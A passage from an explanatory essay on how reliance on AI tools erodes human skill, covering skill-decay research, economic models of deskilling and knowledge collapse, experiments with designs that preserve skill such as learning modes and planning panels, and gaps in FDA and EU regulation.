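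Jarrahi told HCAMag that in many cases the skill is gone and he doesn't think people can redevelop it. This is his opinion, and older research on memory gives some reason to doubt it. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and then learned them again. After a month, relearning a list still took him about a fifth less time than learning it the first time, so he had retained something even though he could no longer recite it. However, he tested only himself, and memorising syllables is very different from exercising professional judgment.

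We know more about how skills fade when people stop using them. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill after training. The loss grew with time and averaged 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which is very large. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, as they did among Casner's pilots. Most people in the 53 studies had learned the skill only recently, though, and someone who has practised for decades may forget more slowly.

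Recovery probably also depends on the circumstances. An endoscopist whose attention has slipped may need only a few weeks of searching without help. An accountant who has forgotten how to value a used oven can look it up or ask a colleague, though there may be nobody to ask if everyone at the firm who knew has forgotten or retired. Relearning a skill in the middle of an emergency is much harder, so airlines have their pilots practise in simulators beforehand.

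## Why would anyone adopt a tool that erodes skill?

The accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks had used their software for more than a decade, and their firm may well have been right to buy it. A tool's benefits usually come immediately, while skills fade slowly. A person who foresees both can still choose the tool, particularly if the later harm will fall on someone else.

Suppose a worker produces 100 units of output a year without a tool. The tool adds 20 units in every year she uses it, but each year of use costs her 3 points of skill, and each lost point lowers her output by one unit a year from then on. Compared with never having had the tool, her gain in year *n* is

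20 − 3(*n* − 1)

| Year | Output without the tool | Output with the tool | Gain that year | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | +20 |
| 5 | 88 | 108 | +8 | +70 |
| 8 | 79 | 99 | −1 | +76 |
| 14 | 61 | 81 | −19 | +7 |
| 20 | 43 | 63 | −37 | −170 |

Her yearly gain turns negative in the eighth year. She is 70 units ahead after five years, falls behind in the fifteenth, and is 170 units behind after twenty. A manager who expects to change jobs in five years would therefore adopt the tool, while a worker with twenty years left before retirement would do better without it.

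Giving up the tool doesn't undo the loss in this example. In the eighth year she produces 99 units with the tool and would produce only 79 without it, so her firm has a reason to keep it even though she produces less than before she got it.

The example is crude because it assumes that skill falls at the same rate forever and that output in twenty years counts as much as output today. Economists have built models that drop both assumptions.

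### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a decision-maker who chooses what share *u* of a worker's job she does with AI. If *S* is what the worker could produce unaided, her output is

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

The first part is the work she does herself, and the second is what she gets from AI. α is the help AI gives regardless of skill, and β*S* is the help that grows with the user's skill. γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. When a consultancy uses AI to fill in template reports, α is high and β is low, so a senior partner gains little more than a new recruit. In client strategy, β is high because an experienced consultant knows what to ask.

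Using AI also changes her skill, according to

rate of change of *S* = κ(*P*(1 − *u*) − *S*)

where *P* is the most skill she could reach and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. Her skill settles at *P*(1 − *u*), so someone who does half her work with AI ends up with half her potential skill.

The decision-maker gives later output less weight, using a discount rate that is roughly one divided by the number of years she looks ahead. For a worker planning ten years ahead it is 0.10. Take the simple case in which β is 1, so that AI helps experts and beginners equally. Caosun and Aral set *P* and γ to 1 and κ to 0.3. If α is also 1, the best share of work to do with AI is

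*u* = (α − κ*P*/(κ + 0.10)) / 2γ = (1 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.125

The worker's output immediately rises by 11 per cent. It then declines as her skill fades, drops below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6 per cent below it. She is still better off by her own reckoning, because she gives the early gains more weight than the distant losses. After discounting, the gains minus the losses are worth about 16 per cent of one year's output.

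Caosun and Aral's first result is that a worker who foresees the whole decline may still adopt the tool. They call this outcome steady-state loss. In this simple case, it happens when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range nobody would adopt the tool, and above it the worker produces more even in the long run. Warnings about skill loss won't change her decision, because she has already taken the loss into account. Her choice isn't necessarily a mistake. It resembles taking out a loan, which leaves her with more money now and less later.

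Their second result is that a worker can fall into an augmentation trap, in which AI leaves her worse off over her whole career than if she had never had it. This can happen when her manager chooses how much she uses AI and plans less far ahead. It can't happen to a worker who chooses her own level of use, foresees the consequences and cares only about output, because she could have chosen not to use AI at all.

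In Caosun and Aral's example, where α is 0.8 and β is 1.3, a worker who plans ten years ahead would do 14 per cent of her work with AI and keep 86 per cent of her potential skill. A manager who plans three years ahead would have her do 26 per cent of her work with AI, leaving her with 75 per cent of her potential skill.

Under the manager's policy, her output eventually settles about 6 per cent below its old level. With a ten-year horizon she still avoids the trap, because the early gains leave her slightly ahead, by about 7 per cent of one year's output, compared with 25 per cent if she had chosen for herself. The same policy would trap workers who plan twenty years ahead, leaving them about 44 per cent of a year's output behind. So people early in their careers are the most likely to be trapped.

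A firm may also ignore reasons for valuing skill that are unrelated to its output. An engineer in a city with many employers needs her coding ability to get her next job, and she may want it for her own projects. An engineer in a company town has less reason to object when her employer's way of working erodes that ability. Workers' power to refuse therefore matters here, as it does in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how well their staff's skills hold up several years later, much as some firms already tie pay to later results.

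People can also erode their own skills if they misjudge the tool. Someone who overestimates the time AI saves, as people did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, will use it too much even when she plans for her whole career. AI companies may reinforce the mistake through short-sighted training, which is called *alignment myopia*. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users' immediate preferences often reward behaviour that saves effort but reveal little about what those users will be able to do later.

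### When the same tool divides a team

Caosun and Aral's third result applies when AI is much more useful to less skilled workers. Beginners then use it most and lose the most practice, which makes them rely on it even more, while experts hardly use it and keep improving.

They illustrate this with a potential skill of 5, α of 2.5 and β of 0.3. Someone who cares only about present output would then choose

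*u* = (2.5 − 0.7*S*) / 2

A worker with a skill of 1.5 would do 72.5 per cent of her work with AI. Her skill would head towards 5 × 0.275, or about 1.4, which is below its current level, so she would use AI even more and eventually lose all her skill. A colleague who starts at 2 would do 55 per cent of her work with AI. Her skill would head towards 2.25, and as it rose she would use AI less, until she reached her full potential. The starting skill that separates these two outcomes is about 1.67.

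That is also the threshold Caosun and Aral publish, so it seems to apply to a decision-maker who gives no weight to future skill. A decision-maker who valued future skill would use less AI, and fewer workers should fall below the threshold. The example still shows how the same software could help a senior employee while preventing a junior one from ever becoming skilled.

They sort uses of AI into five groups by their long-run effect.

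| How much people use AI | Long-run effect | Caosun and Aral's example |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| For part of the work | Worse off | Entry-level financial analysis |
| For all of it | Worse off | Customer-service scripting |
| For part of the work | Better off | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| For all of it | Better off | Data entry |

The examples are guesses, since nobody has measured α and β for these jobs. Even experienced doctors are hard to classify, because the results from colonoscopy are mixed.

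The model's rule for skill loss is also too severe. It implies that airline pilots who fly almost entirely on autopilot should have lost nearly all their manual skill, but Casner's pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. A little practice may preserve much more skill than the model predicts. The rule also leaves out AI that teaches, although in several experiments people did better unaided work after using AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this and add that a worker may gain new skills, such as judging AI output, while losing old ones. Their conclusions are therefore most relevant to jobs in which AI takes over the practice and teaches the worker little.

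### Knowledge collapse

One worker's loss of skill can also harm people who didn't choose to use the tool. A programmer who works out why her program keeps crashing benefits mainly by getting it to run, but if she posts the explanation online, thousands of others can use it. If an AI fixes the crash for her, she has no explanation to share with them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when everyone adopts such a tool. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision usually needs both. When people work to understand their own case, they also produce a little general knowledge, which later generations share. Nobody is rewarded for that contribution, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. The AI in the model gives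 advice about the particular case.

Some invented figures show how accurate advice could eventually lead to worse decisions. Suppose a doctor succeeds only if she is right about both the disease and the patient:

before AI: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

soon after AI arrives: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86

after general knowledge has decayed: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.48

Each doctor gains from the advice at every stage, since 0.95 is better than 0.6. But they would all do better if general knowledge hadn't decayed.

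General knowledge has to be renewed because the world changes, as when a new disease appears. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it by its precision, *X*, and update it each period:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + new contributions) + change in the world

Suppose *X* is 4 and the change in the world is 0.1. If people contribute 3 units, the next stock is 1/(1/7 + 0.1), or about 4.1. If they contribute 2, it falls to 3.75. They need to contribute about 2.7 to keep it at 4.

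As general knowledge declines, people make even less effort, because details about a patient are of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Whether the decline continues until nothing is left depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. In the basic model, if a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4 per cent, a society that starts with too little general knowledge will lose all of it. If AI advice is also accurate enough, the society will lose all its general knowledge however much it starts with. The researchers call this knowledge collapse.

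If effort responds less strongly, general knowledge doesn't collapse, but it still declines as AI becomes more accurate. In both cases, under some technical conditions, long-run welfare peaks at a certain level of accuracy and falls beyond it. This is because making good advice slightly better adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarce.

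Programming forums provide some evidence for the first part of this argument. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. The quality of posts didn't change much, so the drop wasn't just in poor questions. But this shows only that programmers share less in public. They may still be learning, and AI companies may be gathering the same knowledge from private conversations.

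### Limiting accuracy, and the objections to it

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, helping people pool what they have learned always improves welfare, which is a good argument for maintaining public archives and forums.

They also suggest, much more controversially, that a regulator could deliberately make AI's personalised advice less accurate. If general knowledge had declined but could still recover, the regulator would first withhold the advice entirely, so that people had to learn for themselves, and later allow it up to the best level of accuracy.

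Judging by the mathematics, a cap on accuracy would be hard to set. Where collapse is a danger, and as more people pool their knowledge, the best level of accuracy approaches somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent of the level that causes complete collapse. A regulator aiming for the best level would therefore need to know quite precisely where collapse begins. A cap would also immediately leave some patients with worse advice than their doctors could have given them without it.

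Critics object that each generation in the model makes one set of decisions and is then replaced, with no overlap. A real doctor who learns about a disease today will treat patients for another thirty years, so she has a private reason to acquire general knowledge. She can also teach younger colleagues directly. Her long career and her teaching would both slow the decline, though neither would make her consider the full benefit of her knowledge to everyone else.

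They also object that nobody has measured how strongly learning effort responds to its reward. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are well below the critical value of 4, which makes complete collapse look unlikely. Learning effort may respond more strongly, since people can easily stop looking things up. The critical value also depends on how the model links effort to shared knowledge. For instance, if halving effort cut people's contributions to a quarter, the critical value would be 2.

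The objection I would expect to matter most in science is that the basic model assumes AI adds no general knowledge of its own.

AI systems have already helped to predict protein structures and prove theorems. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI supply some general knowledge of its own. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They also let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, and their main result holds only if that improvement is slow enough. The danger is therefore smaller in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in fields where people find out slowly whether an idea was right.

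### Who trains the next experts?

Beginners have traditionally learned by doing the simpler work that AI now does well. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks and so disrupt the passing of unwritten knowledge from experts to novices. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that today's senior experts direct AI well because they spent years developing judgment, and that fewer people are now going through that training.

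*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper revised in October 2026, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm where junior staff do tasks that follow written procedures and senior staff do those that need judgment. In the model, AI companies gradually learn to cover more of the seniors' tasks. Juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work that AI can't yet do reliably.

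In the main scenario, the firm first needs fewer juniors because AI makes each one more productive. Their number reaches its lowest point in 2027, 19 per cent below its 2022 level. Later, juniors with AI take over some of the seniors' work, and their share of the staff rises from 58 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2035. But they learn much less. By 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36 per cent of the old rate, almost entirely because juniors delegate so much. From 2032 it has fewer seniors than it needs.

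The firm could give juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do and have them do it without AI. To train them this way, the firm would have to accept poorer output at first.

| | Main scenario | With training on hard work |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of producing seniors in 2035 (before AI = 1) | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Output lost in 2035 | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Output lost in 2050 | 9.1% | 4.7% |

A manager would reject the training if judged on results in 2035 but want it if judged on results in 2050. Even a patient firm may hesitate to train senior staff, since a rival can hire them away. Some firms do seem to be looking ahead. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff.

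Workers have a lot to lose if their expertise becomes cheap before they retire. Catrinescu estimates that producing one senior expert costs about €433,000, of which the worker bears 93 per cent. Her share includes the salary she gave up while studying and the value of five hours of her own time a week for twenty years. The total depends heavily on how one prices those hours, but the worker would probably bear most of it at any reasonable price.

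The model's early predictions agree only partly with employment data. Catrinescu cites payroll records in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The main scenario predicts a gap of only 8 per cent. It also predicts that firms would need noticeably fewer senior workers by then, whereas senior employment was flat or rising. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to the economic cycle. The predicted date of the low point, 2027, isn't an independent forecast because it follows from how fast Catrinescu assumed firms would adopt AI.

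### The numbers nobody has measured

Jolakoski and colleagues use a broader model of the mind, which divides human ability into reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. As machines become more capable, they affect how each develops and contributes to the other. In this model, AI can strengthen or weaken human ability. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, there is no longer a stable level at which both could settle. If knowledge starts to hold reasoning back, the two can rise and fall in cycles. The researchers describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis, and the model can't be used to tell which outcome is likely without evidence about how strong the effects are.

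The economic models have the same weakness, because their conclusions depend on several quantities that nobody has measured:

| Unmeasured quantity | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| How much AI's help depends on the user's skill | Whether a use of AI leaves workers better or worse off |
| How fast skill fades with partial use, and how fast it returns | How long the early gains last |
| How strongly learning effort responds to its reward | Whether general knowledge can collapse |
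| How fast AI companies and employers turn experts' judgment into something AI can do | When firms need fewer seniors, and how many |

There are some rough substitutes. Caosun and Aral used ratings of how much judgment an occupation requires to estimate how far AI's help depends on skill. The ratings correctly separated three experiments in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from two in which it mainly helped stronger ones. But five experiments is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't test whether anyone's skill declined. Research on fading skills mostly covers people who stopped practising altogether, not people who do a quarter of their work with AI.

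Caosun and Aral propose a more direct test, in which a firm randomly varies how much AI its workers use and tests them without it every six months. The results could easily reverse the advice to the worker in the opening example. The tool leaves her 170 units worse off over twenty years if she loses 3 points of skill a year, but 210 units better off if she loses 1. She breaks even at about 2.1 points a year.

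## Can AI be designed so that its users keep their skill?

If a design slowed the hypothetical worker's loss of skill from 3 points a year to 2, her tool would be worth using even over twenty years. Most designs that attempt this have users do some of the thinking they would otherwise leave to the AI.

### Answering first and consulting afterwards

The early experiments dealt with automation bias, not loss of skill. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, wanted people to notice when an AI was wrong. They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they faced one of three obstacles, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions:

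- They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their mind.
- They saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for it.

Each obstacle gave people a chance to form their own judgment before reading the AI's.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
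| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right, though people who never saw its suggestion did even better. The overall score hardly changed, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people who faced an obstacle must have done about five points worse on the questions the AI got right, presumably because they rejected some correct suggestions. They also rated the system slightly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately.

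Buçinca and colleagues didn't test anyone without the AI afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether the obstacles preserve skill. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial that included such a test. Students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at the time, but they gained the most on a later task without help.

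People may also do more of the thinking themselves if they explain their reasoning to the AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who more often told the AI their reasoning during a game of Connect Four or Othello later played better without it. Those who asked for solutions later played worse, but only in Othello. The players chose how to talk to the AI, so the better ones may have had more reasoning to share. The study's measures of earlier skill didn't explain the pattern, but those measures were poor predictors of unaided play.

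### Planning before delegating

Someone who has an AI write a report may still decide what the report is for and how to divide up the work. These decisions are part of what Engelbart called executive capability. Kewenig and colleagues tried to protect them in a study where 297 American workers wrote two professional briefs with AI, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week.

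For the first brief, about half of the workers had to fill in a panel before the AI would write anything. They entered the message, the intended reader and what that reader should do. A second panel then offered ways to analyse the question and structure the brief. The other workers had an ordinary chat window and could choose whether to plan. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

| | With planning panels | Ordinary chat |
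|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first brief | 28 | 16 |
| Mental load during the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Minutes on the second brief, without panels | 11 | 11 |

The workers with panels wrote better first briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations as scored by an AI judge. People who rated a sample of 107 briefs saw a larger difference. But these workers rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. On the second brief, they took no longer than the others and still wrote slightly better briefs, with clearer instructions to the AI. They may therefore have spent part of the extra 12 minutes learning to plan, which they would need to do only once.

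But the workers had AI for both briefs, so they got better at directing it. The experiment can't show whether they could write a brief alone. Three days later, 65 per cent of those who'd had the panels could say what their first brief had been about, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Only half of the workers answered this follow-up, so the difference is uncertain, but many respondents in both groups had forgotten the subject of a document they had produced only days earlier.

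Planning also didn't become a habit for everyone. Among the workers who had been given the panels, 37 per cent pasted in the wording of the task as their instruction on the second brief, compared with 44 per cent of the others, even though the best briefs earned a £20 bonus.

### Showing people how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) let people ask for as much help as they wanted but told them how they were using it. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then did six different ones alone. Most practised with a chatbot, which explained the method and gave the full answer only if someone asked for it.

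After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note meant to help them judge how much help to ask for. It described how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. A chart placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The researchers also tested a points scheme that rewarded people for taking less help.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Solved in practice | Solved alone |
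|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the groups, people who got feedback solved about 66 per cent of the final problems, compared with 60 per cent for people who had AI without feedback. The researchers had announced in advance that they would test only for an improvement, which requires weaker evidence than testing for a change in either direction. Under the stricter two-direction test, the difference could have been due to chance.

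The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with or without feedback. But after taking one answer, people without feedback took the next one too 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people with feedback. Liu and colleagues worried about reliance building up in this way.

Participants who got feedback found practice no harder than those who had only the AI did, and they did just as well at it. But the experiment lasted only one session, and people might stop reading the feedback after a few weeks.

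The feedback also had little loss to prevent, since the group with AI alone scored only three points below the group without AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that the chatbot itself helped protect skill by explaining first. Fewer than 40 per cent of the people in the AI-only group ever asked it for an answer, whereas 61 per cent of the chatbot group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used theirs mainly for answers. If they are right, a company could protect a good deal of practice just by changing how its chatbot responds when someone pastes in a problem. Testing this would require another group whose chatbot gave answers straight away.

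### Making help dearer

A price on each request should encourage people to try for longer before asking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which people used five clues to put six objects in order. The analysis covered 124 participants, who worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved, and a request cost one group 1.5 cents and another 2.7 cents.

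People made an average of 6.7 requests for help at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. The difference is large, but it is weak evidence because the number of requests varied so much from person to person. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

In the final round, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. People who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who'd had expensive help and 92 for those who'd had none. The higher price may therefore have prevented a loss of speed.

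Wu and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests didn't. An extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy in the final round. More determined people may work alone for longer and learn more, so this doesn't prove that waiting helps. If it does, a charge per request is a poor way to encourage it, because someone who struggles for four minutes before asking is charged the same as someone who asks at once.

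The points scheme in the fractions experiment had a similar weakness. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 if the chatbot had supplied an intermediate result, and 1 if it had supplied the whole answer. People responded by using the chatbot on fewer problems, but they still asked for the full answer on 63 per cent of the problems where they used it. They did no better alone and reported more effort than those who got feedback. The points had no cash value, so charging real money for help might work better, though it would most burden the people who most need help.

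### Hints in place of answers

A chatbot that gives only hints leaves the user to work out the solution. In the Turkish high school, this prevented the drop in pupils' exam results that occurred with the plain chatbot. But Maier and colleagues cite studies in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them rely more on the system. They also cite studies in which users got round the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available.

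The large AI companies introduced modes of this kind in 2025:

- ChatGPT's study mode uses questions, hints and quizzes, and OpenAI lets users turn it on and off during a conversation.
- Claude's Learning mode, according to Anthropic, responds with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" It began as a feature for universities, and Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that all users can now turn it on, or off again, at any time.
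- Guided Learning, in Google's Gemini, also steers users with questions.

According to VentureBeat, a workplace version of Anthropic's coding product pauses partway through a task and asks the developer to contribute, which gives her some practice at the part she would otherwise skip.

Students can easily avoid these learning modes. The University of Pittsburgh tells its students to choose "Learning" from a menu, because the default style is "Normal", and warns them that the mode takes longer than getting a quick answer. A student short of time can switch back in seconds. The modes can also fail when students do use them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing study mode* that its mode sometimes behaves inconsistently and makes mistakes, because it consists of written instructions to the ordinary model.

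OpenAI ran the main trial of study mode itself. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes how the company assigned more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with either study mode or ordinary web searches and videos. Those offered study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time, there was no clear difference. The analysis was unfinished when OpenAI published these results in March 2026.

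This trial compared using study mode with using no AI, so it can't show that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT. At Middlebury, students who had ordinary ChatGPT also outscored those without AI.

Google has tested LearnLM, its model for teaching, with 165 pupils in British schools. Pupils did slightly better on later problems when human tutors worked from LearnLM's drafts than when the tutors wrote everything themselves. The tutors checked each draft before sending it, a safeguard that a pupil using the model alone at home would not have.

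There is little independent evaluation. Edutopia's hands-on review, *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), can show teachers how the mode behaves but not how much a class would learn from it. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of OpenAI's plan to create its own system for measuring what students learn with AI. OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in how learning is measured, though it is developing the system with universities in Estonia and the United States.

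### Practice and tests without AI

People can also protect a skill by working without the tool regularly, whatever its design. Airlines have the most experience of this. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it issued a rule requiring simulator training in stalls and in flying by hand with unreliable speed readings, two of the problems the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced.

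Haslbeck and Hoermann's findings on recent practice support the policy, but Casner's pilots had more trouble with mental tasks than with handling the controls. A pilot who steers by hand on a clear day with the map display on is practising control handling, the skill that lasts best, and gets little practice at navigating.

Offices and hospitals could schedule similar practice. Suppose a translator produces 100 pages a month alone and 120 with AI. If she works without AI one day in ten, her monthly output is

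0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118 pages

so the practice costs her less than 2 per cent of her output. If AI let her produce 300 pages, the same arrangement would cost nearly 7 per cent. The better the tool, the more expensive it is to put down, although one day in ten can never cost more than a tenth of her output.

Nobody knows whether working without AI one day in ten would be enough to keep a skill. The doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies all kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Japanese doctors seem to have kept up their detection rate. Neither hospital system had set up the unaided work as practice. It might do more good if doctors knew it was meant as practice and learned afterwards what they had missed.

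Regular tests can show whether people who use AI are losing their own skill. Doctors who read mammograms for England's breast-screening programme already take a test with sets of difficult cases with known answers. A hospital that introduced AI could use such a test to find out whether its doctors had become worse at reading mammograms unaided, which their daily results with AI would conceal. The test wouldn't restore anyone's skill, but it would show who needs practice, so the hospital wouldn't have to impose the same practice schedule on everybody.

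### Preventing a loss or producing a gain

A design can preserve skill better than ordinary AI and still leave people no more skilled than if they had never used AI. The table compares each measure with no AI, based on tests people took without help.

| Measure | Later unaided result, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing functions | Not tested |
| Planning panels | Not tested |
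| Feedback on use | About the same |
| Dearer help | About the same |
| Guided tutor in the Turkish school | About the same |
| Study mode | Better in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience |
| Hints written by ChatGPT (Pardos and Bhandari) | Better |

Feedback and prices mostly work by restoring the practice that AI took away. At best, this should make people as skilled as those who practised without AI. For them to become more skilled than that, the AI has to supply something they would otherwise lack, such as a clear explanation or a good example. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them strong AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters alone than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors.

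Ordinary chatbots sometimes do this too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists a trial at Jinan University in China where medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or conventional internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI. Dental students at Wuhan University who had ChatGPT and instructional videos scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical test than students who had only the videos. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. That suited students learning about a topic, but it might not have suited students learning to write.

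### Would anyone leave these measures on?

Users and employers may prefer the faster tool. The planning panels added 12 minutes to a 16-minute job and made the AI seem less helpful, so many people would close them if they could. A manager who will be gone in three years has little reason to insist that staff use them. An AI company that slows its product down may lose customers to one that doesn't.

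One reply is that users' ratings are a poor guide to what helps them. The workers with planning panels wrote better briefs but liked the AI less. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Designers therefore have good reason to measure results as well as satisfaction, but measuring them won't stop a dissatisfied user from switching to another product.

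A more practical reply is to use measures that add little effort, and only where they matter. Feedback didn't make practice feel harder, and a chatbot that explains first still gives the answer to anyone who asks. A trainee translator needs at least one of these measures, while someone translating a parking notice needs neither. The trainee might agree in advance to a setting that she would turn off in the middle of a difficult page. Her employer or teacher could control the setting, although she could still open another chatbot on her phone.

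When a user's loss of skill would harm other people, rules can require practice instead of leaving it to the user. Pilots can't opt out of simulator checks, and an airline can't undercut its rivals by skipping them, because the rules apply to every airline. A law firm that has its junior staff draft contracts without AI one day a week could be undercut by a rival that doesn't, because no such rule binds them both.

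## Which AI systems that people depend on escape regulation?

Few employers whose staff depend on AI face a rule like the one that makes airlines give their pilots simulator checks. There are three separate gaps:

- Some systems fall outside the rules or qualify for an exemption.
- Others come under rules that don't apply yet.
- People use permitted products in ways nobody approved, as when an employee uses a chatbot without telling her employer.

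A legislature can remove an exemption or make a rule take effect sooner, but it can do much less about employees using chatbots on their own phones.

### What the seller says a product is for

In 2016 the US Congress decided that some software that helps doctors make decisions doesn't count as a medical device, so its makers don't need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four criteria for this exemption:

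- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on the software.

Colonoscopy AI fails the first test because it analyses video. Software that warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations can pass all four tests, and pharmacists may depend on it every day. The CITI Program, an American training provider, lists such alerts among typical examples of exempt software.

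In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach with new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Previously, software had to offer a doctor more than one option to avoid the device rules. Now the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't changed its reading of the law and doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A later administration could therefore withdraw this leniency.

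According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency no longer considers the level of automation or time pressure when it decides whether software merely supports a decision. But Cooley explains that the agency has moved automation bias to the fourth criterion in its guidance and still regulates software whose recommendations need an immediate response.

The fourth criterion comes closest to a rule about skill, but it covers only what the software shows the doctor. A doctor who can no longer judge a diagnosis may read the reasons for it and still not know whether it is right. The software would stay exempt even if its users became less able to review it.

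OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, became widely used without FDA clearance. In July 2025 the company said that more than 40 per cent of American doctors used it daily, though daily use doesn't necessarily mean dependence.

General chatbots mostly escape medical device regulation because it depends on what a maker intends a product to do, and their makers don't usually market them for diagnosis. The FDA still applies its device policies to patient software that meets the definition of a device. An app sold for checking symptoms may therefore need review, while a patient can ask about the same symptoms on a general chatbot that nobody has reviewed as a medical product.

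European law also relies heavily on a product's intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Neither the American exemption nor the European definition depends on how many people can no longer manage without the product.

### Europe's postponed duties

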